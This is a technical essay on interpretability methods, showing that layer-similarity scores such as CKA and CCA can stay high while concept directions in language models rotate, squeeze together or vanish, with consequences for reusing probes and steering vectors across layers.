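$$Xw = Y(A^{-1}w),$$

so any weighted sum of coordinates in the earlier layer is also available in the later one. Every canonical correlation is 1, and so is any average of them. The difference in means now moves to $A^\top v$ (rescaled to unit length), whereas a probe's weights move to $A^{-1}w$. For a rotation these two matrices are the same, so the concept direction and the probe turn together. For other linear maps they can turn in opposite ways.

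If the layer after the one being compared is fully connected, multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. This is a reason for a similarity score to ignore all invertible linear maps, as CCA does. Kornblith and colleagues objected that these maps are not all equivalent for training, since gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks with different random starts end up with similar large principal components. They kept the invariance to rotation because rotating a layer preserves the distances between inputs and, with suitably symmetric starting weights, doesn't affect how a network trains.

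These arguments suit comparisons between networks, but layers within one residual stream share coordinates, which both scores ignore. Training fits the network's later weights to any rotation between layers, but it does not adjust a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change a model's behaviour) or a probe copied from an earlier layer.

### Two concepts exchange axes

This example uses four statements, one for each combination of true or false and polite or rude. In the earlier layer, the first coordinate encodes truth and the second encodes politeness, with equal strength. The table shows two possible later layers.

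| Statement | Earlier layer | Later layer, axes exchanged | Later layer, concepts squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, polite | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| True, rude | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0.12, −0.12) |
| False, polite | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−0.12, 0.12) |
| False, rude | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, −1.41) |

Swapping the axes doesn't change any distance or inner product between the statements. The Gram matrices are identical, so CKA and Procrustes similarity are 1, and both canonical correlations are also 1. But the truth direction has moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the politeness direction from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so each has a cosine of 0 with its earlier position.

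In the later layer, the old truth direction measures politeness. The rule "call it true if the first coordinate is positive" now labels both polite statements true and both rude ones false, so it is right about truth half the time. Adding the old truth vector to the later layer's activations would make them more polite but no more true. This change can't be detected from any of the layer scores in this example, because they all stay the same.

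In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer transformers with 768 coordinates, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Before training, Oskin inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the layers that turns every activation vector by exactly 90 degrees, and added a loss term that controlled how far each layer's activations pointed towards the model's prediction. Seven of eight training runs gave a usable model. Their average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 19.3, against 19.2 for ordinary models. Oskin did not compute CKA across the inserted rotation, but the formula above gives a score of 1, even though every concept direction just after the rotation is perpendicular to the same concept's direction just before it.

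A layer adds an update to the residual stream. Turning every activation vector by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length takes an update $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times as long as the vector, or 1.41 times for 90 degrees. Gahtan and colleagues measured average ratios of update size to stream size of 0.18 to 0.54. Updates of that size would allow a uniform turn of about 10 to 31 degrees per layer if they did nothing else, so larger uniform turns normally need several layers. A single concept direction can turn faster, because turning one direction takes a much smaller update than turning them all.

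### Two concepts squeezed together

The last column of the table comes from a linear map that is not a rotation. It moves the truth direction to (0.77, 0.64) and the politeness direction to (0.64, 0.77). Each turns 40 degrees towards the other, so the angle between them shrinks from 90 degrees to 10.

The map is invertible, so mean CCA is still 1. For CKA, let $\phi$ be the new angle between the two directions. The numerator $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$ and the two norms in the denominator are proportional to $2$, $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos^2\phi}$, which gives

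$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2+2\cos^2\phi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\cos^2\phi}}.$$

When the two concept directions are 10 degrees apart, CKA falls to 0.71 because the variance is no longer evenly spread. What the concepts share now accounts for over 99 per cent of the variance, and what distinguishes them accounts for less than 1 per cent.

| Measure | Axes exchanged | Concepts squeezed |
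|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.77 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Cosine between old and new truth directions | 0 | 0.77 |
| Angle between truth and politeness in the later layer | 90° | 10° |

The truth direction has turned less in the example with the lower CKA. CKA depends on the relations among the inputs, which have changed only in the squeezed layer.

The squeeze also makes the probe and the difference in means point in different directions. A probe that recovers truth exactly now needs the weights (4.41, −3.70). These point 40 degrees away from the original truth direction, on the opposite side from the new one, so the probe and the concept direction are 80 degrees apart. The weights are also 5.8 times as long as before, which multiplies any noise in the later layer by 5.8. Mean CCA does not measure this amplification. The difference in means is a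 worse readout than the probe, because projecting onto it gives truth plus 0.98 times politeness. The projection still puts the four statements on the correct sides of zero, but the two in the middle rows are only 0.015 from zero.

### How far directions turn in trained models

Oskin also measured nine ordinary models of the same design, trained on web text from different random starts. Five were usable. The set of concept directions turned by about 29 degrees between one layer and the next. To test whether a single rotation explained this, Oskin fitted one to about 250,000 activation vectors from ordinary text, without using the concepts, and applied it to the concept directions. It predicted their positions in the next layer with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they had not moved. A rotation fitted to one set of inputs kept 98 to 99 per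 cent of its accuracy on another.

A layer can rotate activations even though it only adds to them. If it adds to an activation vector a perpendicular vector 0.55 times as long, the sum points 29 degrees away from the original and is 14 per cent longer. More generally, Oskin approximates a layer's update as a matrix $A$ times the incoming activation, so the whole layer multiplies the activation by $I + A$. If $A$ is symmetric, this stretches the activations along fixed axes and contributes no overall rotation. The antisymmetric part of $A$, which changes sign when rows and columns swap, produces the rotation. Its share was 0.675 to 0.687 in the trained models, against 0.706 for a random matrix. By this measure, the layers have almost no tendency to keep directions in place.

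Oskin's main finding concerns how the model produces its answer. The model scores possible next tokens by comparing its final activation with one fixed direction per token, and through most of the network the concepts lie nearly perpendicular to these read-out directions. Later layers add the answer as new content instead of rotating a concept onto the read-out directions. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation of the whole activation matrix explains only 0.38 of the change, 64 per cent of the resulting activation is new content, and the activations become 1.74 times as long, whereas a rotation would leave their length unchanged. Oskin accordingly states that the untouched network doesn't perform rotation at any depth. This is compatible with a turn of 29 degrees per layer because the concept directions turn among themselves, within the part of the space that the read-out discards. CKA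 over those layers could fall because of the new content, but not because of this shared turn.

The evidence from larger models includes more concepts but has weaker controls. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) covers 29 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and 17 concepts, including deception, sentiment and negation. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of sentences and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the final token in every layer. Henry then plotted how well each layer separates the two groups and divided the network into regions at the low points of that curve. Within a region, the concept becomes more separable and then less so.

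The cosine between a concept's direction at the start and end of a region averaged 0.285, or about 73 degrees, over 493 combinations of concept and model. More than nine in ten combinations averaged below 0.5, and no model had a mean above 0.489.

Estimation error can also make two directions differ, so Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models the halves agreed with a mean cosine of 0.970. The check covers only the layer where the concept is most separable, and so where its direction is easiest to estimate. Henry notes that the direction at the start of a region is noisier and that nobody measured its noise floor. If the errors at the two ends are independent, noise alone could explain the cosine of 0.285 only if two estimates at the starting layer agreed with a cosine of about 0.08. That is unlikely as an average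 over all regions, but quite possible where the concept is barely present at the start. In those cases the low cosine reflects a direction forming rather than an existing one turning.

Several other features of the measurement affect the number:

- Henry takes absolute values, so a direction that reverses completely counts as one that has not moved.
- Each layer's direction is a separate estimate. Nothing tracks one direction through the network, and the "rotation" is the difference between successive estimates.
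- The average depends on where the method cuts the network. Longer regions have lower cosines, with a correlation of −0.53 between cosine and number of layers, and counting every region equally gives 0.342.

In the August revision, Henry still reported that directions turn, but changed the May version's figure of 0.233 to 0.285 and withdrew some of its claims. Henry no longer claims that a direction, once settled, stays stable through the remaining layers. The mean cosine one layer past the end of a region is 0.828, and the earlier figure of 0.942 had included many cases that compared the final layer with itself. Henry also withdrew the claim that the layer just past a region is an especially good place to intervene, after it did no better than other layers at a similar depth.

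The size of the turn is less certain. Henry's average loss of cosine per layer is 0.586 for the 12-layer GPT-2, or about 65 degrees. Oskin reports 29 degrees for models of the same size and shape. The two papers used different training runs, concepts and inputs, and estimation error inflates Henry's figure, but neither paper shows how much each of these contributes to the difference.

Steering vectors turn at a similar pace across layers. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to construct directions for willingness to take risks in four chat models with 28 to 34 layers. Some methods used descriptions of a risk-taking person, and others used the model's own choices in a card game or a balloon-pumping game. The absolute cosine between directions constructed two layers apart with the same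 method was about 0.5. At eight layers apart, it was close to the level for random vectors, about 0.01 in a space of this size.

These two values are consistent with each layer turning the direction a new way. The cosines would then multiply, so a cosine of 0.5 two layers apart implies 0.06 eight layers apart. Henry's average over all models, a cosine of about 0.7 between neighbouring layers, also implies 0.5 two layers apart. This agreement is encouraging because the methods differ so much, but both studies estimate each layer's direction separately and share that source of error.

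Unlike the other eight, one of the nine methods gave a direction that still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself 14 to 16 layers away. It is also the only method that averages activations over the model's own generated responses. The others read them at the end of a prompt or over short neutral texts. How far a direction turns can therefore depend on how a researcher obtains it, so giving a single rate of turning for a model would be misleading.

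### Does a shared turn lose anything?

One could reply that a score of 1 is correct if every concept turns in the same way, because the later layer then contains the same information in the same arrangement.

A shared rotation doesn't affect how well a probe works if the probe is refitted at each layer. If the rotation $Q$ turns an activation $x$ (written as a row) into $xQ$, a probe with weights $Q^\top w$ gives the same output as before, since $xQQ^\top w = xw$. The new weight vector is as long as the old one, so a training method that penalises large weights finds it just as easily. The rotation therefore doesn't matter if the only question is whether each layer has a good linear readout of truth.

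The reply fails when a vector is reused at another layer. The old weights applied to the new activation give $xQw$, which generally differs from $xw$. The following table shows the effect in an idealised case where the two classes are four standard deviations apart along the concept direction and the noise is equal in all directions. The angles are those reported above, and the accuracies are calculated.

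| Turn between the layers | Cosine | Accuracy, probe refitted | Accuracy, old direction reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 29° (one layer, Oskin) | 0.87 | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| 60° (two layers, Kocielnik and colleagues) | 0.50 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 73° (start to end of a region, Henry) | 0.285 | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| 90° | 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% |

Reusing the old direction one layer away makes the detector only slightly worse here, which may explain why the problem is easy to miss. Real layers don't have equal noise in all directions, and the detector can get much worse if a strong, unrelated signal lies along the old direction in the new layer. In the example with exchanged axes, the detector accurately measured the wrong concept.

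Steering has the same difficulty. If a steering vector is 60 degrees from the concept's current direction, its component along that direction has half the vector's length. The perpendicular component has 87 per cent of the length, and its effects are unknown. Kocielnik and colleagues avoided this by estimating a separate direction at each layer and adding it only at that layer. They also computed the cosines between directions within each layer, then averaged those cosines over layers. Averaging the directions over layers first changed the cosines by a factor of about eight. Ways to carry a direction between layers are in the later section on what to measure when one concept matters.

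### Do the angles between concepts stay constant?

A shared rotation has a consequence that anyone can check. If the directions of two concepts move from $v_a$ and $v_b$ to $Q^\top v_a$ and $Q^\top v_b$, their inner product is

$$(Q^\top v_a)^\top (Q^\top v_b) = v_a^\top QQ^\top v_b = v_a^\top v_b.$$

The angle between any two concept directions within a layer must therefore be the same in every layer. Swapping the axes meets this condition, since truth and politeness remain perpendicular, but the squeeze does not.

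A pass is weak evidence when the concepts start out nearly perpendicular. In a space of several thousand dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so two concepts that turned independently would usually still be at about 90 degrees. Oskin's test is stricter because the rotation comes from ordinary text and has to predict where each concept goes, not just preserve the angles between them.

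By that test, most but not all of the turn in Oskin's models is shared. Assuming no movement gives an $R^2$ of 0.76. Including the common rotation raises it to 0.93, which removes about 70 per cent of the error. For directions of unit length, the remaining error corresponds to each concept turning about 15 degrees per layer on its own.

The risk-taking directions are less orderly. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the coordinate frame rotates while the relations between directions stay fixed. Cosines between different families of methods were mostly flat with depth, which fits that conclusion, but most were also close to zero throughout, as they would be if the directions turned independently. Cosines within a family are more informative, and they rose steeply in two of the three groups analysed. The fitted slopes were 0.72 for directions based on task instructions and 0.74 for directions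 that move the model's self-description, which implies an increase of about 0.36 over the middle half of the network. These directions converge as they turn, so one shared rotation can't account for the change.

The size of the turn also suggests that these steering directions turn faster than the activations as a whole. Rotating every activation vector by 60 degrees in two layers would require updates that average at least 0.52 times the size of the stream. Among the models Gahtan and colleagues measured, only the 12-layer one had updates that large. The steering directions came from different models and inputs, so this comparison is only suggestive.

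A 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, cited in the companion paper *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), found that the geometry of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable across depth, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers. The geometry would be stable whether the concept directions all rotated together or didn't rotate at all.

A change of instructions can nearly reverse a concept direction. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models true and false statements, with instructions either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer they computed one truth direction from the honest runs and another from the lying runs, labelling the statements by their actual truth in both cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers. From about layer 9 they moved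 apart, became perpendicular, and ended up nearly opposite.

The paper calls this layer-wise rotation, but it compares two directions within each layer rather than following one direction across layers. A rotation applied to all inputs would have kept the two directions parallel, so the change depended on the instruction. A plausible explanation is that the late layers mainly represent the answer the model is about to give. The prompts ask whether a statement is true or false, so a model told to lie should answer "False" to a true statement. The contrast between true and false statements would then reverse without any change in how the model represents "True" and "False" as answers.

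Yang and colleagues measured the turn as the largest drop in cosine from a layer in the first half of the network to one in the second half, which can be at most 2. The drop averaged 1.45 over the lying prompts and 1.40 in a spatial task, where the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint. Both averages were far above the range produced by shuffled labels. For prompts that told the model to agree with a mistaken user, the average was 1.16, and shuffled labels often produced drops at least as large ($p = 0.63$). The researchers also copied activations from the lying runs into the honest runs at a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This shifted both the answers and the truth direction. They interpret this as a sign that the two shifts have a common cause, since the experiment doesn't show that the turn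 itself produces the lie.

A researcher could miss this reversal by computing CKA separately for each instruction. One rotation might map an early layer's activations onto a late layer's for the honest inputs, and a different rotation might do so for the lying inputs, giving a score of 1 in both cases. Pooling the inputs would lower the score because no single rotation fits both sets.

None of the four studies reports CKA alongside its cosines or fitted rotations, and Henry's companion paper leaves a comparison with CKA to future work. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues found a mean CKA of 0.964 between neighbouring layers, and Henry found a mean cosine of 0.205 between a concept's directions at the start and end of a region. These results show that high CKA and low cosines both occur in the same model, but they aren't a direct comparison, because the inputs differ and a region can span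 many layers. CKA stays the same when all concepts turn together, however far they turn. It can fall when they turn differently, as it did with the squeeze, but the two concepts there accounted for all of the layer's variance, and a concept with a small share of the variance affects CKA much less.

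## How much does one direction count in the layer score?

Erasing a direction that holds 1 per cent of a layer's variance usually lowers linear CKA by less than 0.01. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance counts a hundredth as much. Mean CCA weights all directions equally, but a layer has hundreds or thousands of them, so each one has little effect on the mean. A concept can therefore disappear between two layers without noticeably lowering either score, especially if few of the inputs contain it.

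### CKA as a weighted sum

Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the earlier layer's $i$-th principal component and $\lambda'_j$ the variance of the later layer's $j$-th. Let $c_{ij}$ be the correlation, over the inputs, between the positions on those two components. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA and mean squared CCA are sums of the same squared correlations with different weights. For two layers with $d$ dimensions each,

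$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,c_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}, \qquad \text{mean squared CCA} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}^2.$$

In CKA, a component that both layers share contributes its variance twice, once from each layer, which is why the variance ends up squared.

In the first section's example of four statements about cities and numbers, the topic component has nine times the variance of the truth component in both layers, so it gets 81 times the weight. Topic correlates perfectly between the layers, and truth correlates at 0.6. The weighted average of the squared correlations is $(81 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0.36)/82$, or 0.992, the same value calculated there from the Gram matrices. With equal weights, the average would be 0.68.

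### Replacing one direction with noise

Suppose the later layer copies the earlier one except along component $k$, where it has noise of the same variance, uncorrelated with anything in the earlier layer. All the matching correlations are then 1 except the $k$-th, which is 0, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2-\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = 1 - p^2R.$$

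The last step follows from the definitions of the variance share $p$ and the participation ratio $R$. Procrustes similarity weights each component by its variance, so the score is $1-p$. Mean CCA averages $d-1$ canonical correlations of one and a single correlation of zero, which gives $1-1/d$.

| Variance share $p$ | Participation ratio $R$ | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA, $d=768$ |
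|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 | 0.99998 | 0.999 | 0.9987 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.9987 |
| 1% | 25 | 0.9975 | 0.99 | 0.9987 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9987 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.9875 | 0.95 | 0.9987 |
| 5% | 25 | 0.9375 | 0.95 | 0.9987 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.9987 |

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the CKA and Procrustes results in terms of the variances. They tested the formulas on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains by replacing one principal component at a time with random numbers of the same variance. The measured scores were close to those given by the formulas.

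CKA falls less than Procrustes similarity when the direction's share of the variance, $p$, is below $1/R$, and more when $p$ is above it. When $R = 25$, for example, CKA falls less for every direction with under 4 per cent of the variance.

The participation ratio depends on the inputs as well as the model. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) measured it for 170 image models on six datasets. The average ratio for DINOv2, a family of image models, was 228 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and 16 on a set of satellite images. Replacing a direction that carries 1 per cent of the variance would lower CKA to 0.977 on CIFAR-100 and 0.998 on the satellite images.

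The formula can also be turned around. If two layers have a CKA of $s$, the entire shortfall could come from the loss of a single direction with variance share $\sqrt{(1-s)/R}$:

| CKA | $R=2$ | $R=10$ | $R=25$ | $R=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.1% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 15.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.90 | 22.4% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% |

The average CKA between neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B is 0.964. If $R$ were 25, a direction with 3.8 per cent of the variance could be lost completely at that score. A single layer could easily do this. To cancel the old values of a direction with a share $p$ of the variance and write unrelated ones, the update has to be $\sqrt{2p}$ times the size of the stream, which is 14 per cent for a direction with 1 per cent of the variance. The average updates that Gahtan and colleagues measured were larger than 14 per cent in every model.

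Replacing several components lowers the layer score by $R\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is component $k$'s share of the variance. With $R=25$, replacing a hundred components that each hold 0.1 per cent of the variance lowers the score by 0.0025. Replacing one component that holds 1 per cent lowers it by the same amount, although the hundred together hold ten times as much variance.

Two simplifications in this calculation turn out not to matter much. Concept directions rarely coincide with principal components, but for any unit vector $v$ the exact result is

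$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1-b}{\sqrt{1-2b+2p^2R}}, \qquad b = \frac{\lVert\Sigma v\rVert^2}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2},$$

and when $b$ is small this is again about $1-p^2R$. If $v$ is the difference-in-means direction, the replacement leaves both classes with the same mean activation, so a least-squares probe fitted to the new layer finds nothing. The direction may also keep part of its content. If its old and new values still correlate at $\rho$, CKA is $1-p^2R(1-\rho^2)$, Procrustes similarity is $1-p(1-\rho)$ and mean CCA is $1-(1-\rho)/d$. The four statements have $p=0.1$, $R=1.22$, $\rho=0.6$ and $d=2$, and the formulas return the scores in the first section's table: 0.992, 0.96 and 0.80.

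Some researchers convert these cosines to angles, which spreads out values near 1. Cloos and colleagues use $1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\cdot)$. For a lost direction with $p=1\%$ and $R=25$, the angular version of Procrustes similarity is 0.91 instead of 0.99, and angular CKA is 0.955 instead of 0.9975. The drop is easier to see on this scale, but the conversion also enlarges small differences unrelated to the concept.

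### Deleting a direction

Deletion lowers the scores less than replacement because it adds no unrelated variance to the later layer. Removing component $k$ takes $\lambda_k^2$ out of the numerator of CKA and also shrinks one of the two norms in the denominator:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2-\lambda_k^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2-\lambda_k^2}} = \sqrt{1-p^2R}.$$

Suppose two layers are identical except that one lacks a single principal component, which carries a fraction $p$ of the other layer's variance. Their linear CKA is $\sqrt{1-Rp^2}$, where $R$ is the participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions) of the full layer. For $p=1\%$ and $R=25$, this is 0.9987. Procrustes similarity is $\sqrt{1-p}$. Mean CCA is exactly 1 if the average runs over the dimensions of the narrower layer, because the remaining dimensions match perfectly.

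A test by Raju can be used to check the deletion formula. Raju deleted components from artificial activations, strongest first, and compared what was left with the original. The singular values fell off as 100, 50, 33.3 and so on, so the variances were proportional to $1/i^2$. With many components, the strongest has $p = 6/\pi^2$, or 61 per cent of the variance, and $R$ is 2.5.

| Components removed | CKA measured by Raju | CKA from the formula |
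|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Losing the strongest component therefore costs most of the score, even though every other component is untouched.

Raju also tested the effect of disturbing only the weak components. The artificial activations had 512 dimensions, with the variance of the $i$-th component proportional to $i^{-1.5}$ to resemble the last layers of trained networks. The 34 strongest components held 90 per cent of the variance, and Raju added noise to the other 478. CKA stayed above 0.999 when the noise was weak, but approached zero once the noise was much larger than those components' original variance.

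By the replacement formula, CKA would still be 0.9997 if noise of the same variance replaced all 478 weak components. Procrustes similarity would be 0.90 and mean CCA 0.07. CKA can thus stay near 1 when noise has replaced most of a layer's dimensions, as long as none of them gains variance.

### Rare concepts

A concept's variance share depends on how many inputs contain it. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the inputs has the concept, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two class means. The overall mean lies between the class means, $(1-q)\Delta$ from the mean of the inputs with the concept and $q\Delta$ from the mean of the others. The variance that the concept contributes is therefore

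$$q\,(1-q)^2\Delta^2 + (1-q)\,q^2\Delta^2 = q(1-q)\,\Delta^2.$$

The variance a concept contributes is largest when half the inputs have the concept, and for a rare concept it is roughly proportional to the concept's frequency, $q$. The table starts with a concept that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in a balanced sample, then lowers its frequency while keeping the gap and the rest of the layer's variance fixed. The values are calculated with $R=25$ and no other variation along the direction.

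| Inputs with the concept | Variance share | Drop in CKA if the concept is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.36% | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.000004 |
| 0.1% | 0.004% | 0.00000004 |

A concept in 1 per cent of the inputs would count as much as it does in the balanced sample only if the gap between its class means were five times as large. The model represents the concept the same way in every row, so a detector that separates the classes well in the balanced sample does equally well in the others. Its error rates depend on the gap relative to the spread within each class. In real layers, other features also vary along the direction and increase its share of the variance, but we can't tell from that increase whether the concept has been preserved.

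When $q=0$, none of the skin photographs in the sample carries a timestamp, so the Gram matrices contain no information about how the layers represent timestamps. CKA will be the same whether the later layer preserves the timestamp direction or erases it, and adding more photographs without timestamps won't change that. This matters for concepts that people want to monitor, such as deception, which may be almost absent from the ordinary web text used to compute layer scores.

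A concept can also explain less of a layer's variance because it was rare in the training data. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several independent features of the same input. They measured each feature's strength as the share of a layer's variance it explains, which for a yes-or-no feature is $q(1-q)\Delta^2$ divided by the total variance. Features that were more common in training, simpler or learned earlier tended to explain more variance, even when the network computed all the features equally well.

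### Deleting BERT's weakest components

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether similarity scores respond when a layer loses information that matters for a task. They used BERT, a language model whose standard version has 768 coordinates per layer. They deleted a layer's principal components one by one, starting with those of lowest variance, and compared what remained with the full layer. At each stage they also trained a linear probe on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews.

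To decide when a score had changed enough to count, they compared the same layer in copies of BERT that started training from different random values. They called a deletion detectable once the distance between the truncated and the full layer exceeded the distance between these copies. Each measure therefore has its own threshold, and a measure on which the copies look very different needs a larger change to pass it. The results for BERT's last layer were:

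| Measure | Components deleted at the threshold | Components left, of 768 | Accuracy of the sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None deleted | – | 768 | 80% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time the change in CKA exceeded the threshold, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A concept that depended mostly on the 745 weaker components could have disappeared by then, although sentiment did not depend on them entirely.

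The threshold test shows only when a deletion becomes detectable, so Ding and colleagues also tested whether larger distances go with larger losses of accuracy. For each of BERT's last five layers, they made 140 versions from ten copies of the model and 14 levels of deletion, then calculated the rank correlation between distance and loss. The correlation averaged 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. CKA was the least sensitive of these measures to deletion, but its distances still tended to rise with the loss of accuracy.

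When the versions differed in depth instead, CKA did slightly better than Procrustes, at 0.91 against 0.89 for sentiment, and projection-weighted CCA was lowest at 0.83. Projection-weighted CCA placed layer 7 of one copy of BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own copy. Weighting by variance makes CKA less sensitive to differences in weak components between copies, but it also makes CKA insensitive to the loss of a weak concept.

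In *Normalized Space Alignment*, Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024) repeated the deletion test on the image classifier ResNet-18. Averaged over the first and last layers, CKA passed the threshold after they deleted 99 per cent of the components. A measure based on the shape of the cloud of activations passed it after 96 per cent were deleted, and their own measure, which compares distances between inputs, after about 90 per cent. They did not train probes on the truncated layers, so their test shows how insensitive CKA is to weak components but not what information the deletions removed.

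Larger language models show the same dependence on a few components, even when no components are deleted. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) computed the average CKA between each layer of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and its neighbours, using activations at the last token. They then used CCA to compare only the strongest principal components of the same layers. The first component hardly changed from layer to layer. The similarity of the top three closely followed CKA, dropping sharply at the same depths, but the similarity of the top ten did not show that pattern.

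Across layers, the rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the top three components was 0.86 to 0.95 on four of five datasets. On the fifth it was only 0.41, but including a fourth component raised it to 0.79. In the 13-billion-parameter version it was at least 0.88 on every dataset. These correlations suggest that in this model a drop in CKA mostly reflects a change in three or four directions out of 4,096. However, they only measure how CKA changes with depth, so the other components may still contribute to its level.

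### Data built to score high

Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method for increasing a quantity, until the similarity between this artificial data and a set of brain recordings was close to 1. As they adjusted the data, they measured whether a linear classifier could read the task from it and how well it predicted each principal component of the recordings.

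The strongest component appeared first, and components with little variance appeared only when CKA was already high. These weaker components appeared much earlier when the researchers maximised Procrustes similarity instead. To test whether this pattern was specific to brain recordings, they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variance along each component. The components appeared at nearly the same scores, so the order depended mainly on how the variance was distributed.

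In one dataset, monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to attend to either their colour or their motion. A classifier could identify which of the two the monkey was attending to from the original recordings. It did this less well from artificial data optimised for CKA, even with CKA near 1. The artificial data matched the strong components of the recordings but lacked part of the signal about the task.

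The score at which task information became decodable varied with both the measure and the dataset. On a similar dataset from another laboratory, the classifier had gained 90 per cent of the possible accuracy at scores ranging from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes similarity, the score was about 0.5 on that dataset and 0.8 on the one described above. A cut-off such as "CKA above 0.95" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of information about a concept.

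Cloos and colleagues also optimised two scores at once to find which combinations are possible. On the dataset they used for this, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Procrustes similarity is therefore the stricter of the two, although at $1-p$ it too barely changes when a direction with 0.1 per cent of the variance is lost.

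An optimiser maximising a similarity score makes whichever changes raise the score most easily, and Cloos and colleagues note that their results reflect the optimiser as well as the measure. Transformer layers are not trained to maximise CKA with the layer before them. The experiment shows that a high score can occur even when task information is missing, but not how often this happens between real layers.

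### Are low-variance directions just noise?

One could argue that CKA is right to ignore weak directions because they contain little of interest. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA were built on a similar idea. Kornblith and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They compared the last hidden layers of two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, and found that the networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, the number of image classes. If separately trained networks share only their strongest components, the rest may be an accident of training.

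In some networks, the weakest components contain very little information. *State of Mind* (2026) describes a model of human brain activity whose internal state has 2,048 dimensions. Linear probes that used only its strongest 100 or so components did 90 per cent as well as probes that used all of them. In *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026), classifiers trained on three neighbouring components at a time identified an image's class well from components 4 to 6, but performed at chance beyond the 20th.

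Even these two cases support only part of the defence. In the brain-activity model, the top twelve components gave half of the full probe score, so components 13 to 100 held much of the information. If the variance falls off steeply, those components count for little in CKA. A measure that ignored only the last 1,900 or so components would lose little that these probes use.

In other models, the strongest components lack the information. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 language models using the same sentences in ten languages. In some layers of the larger BLOOM models, the Qwen3 models and SmolLM3, two principal components held 98 per cent of the variance. The researchers trained one probe to identify the language from the strongest components and another to identify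 it from everything else. In these layers, the first probe was right about 10 per cent of the time, which is chance level, and the second was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The pattern held for layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B and layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3-3B.

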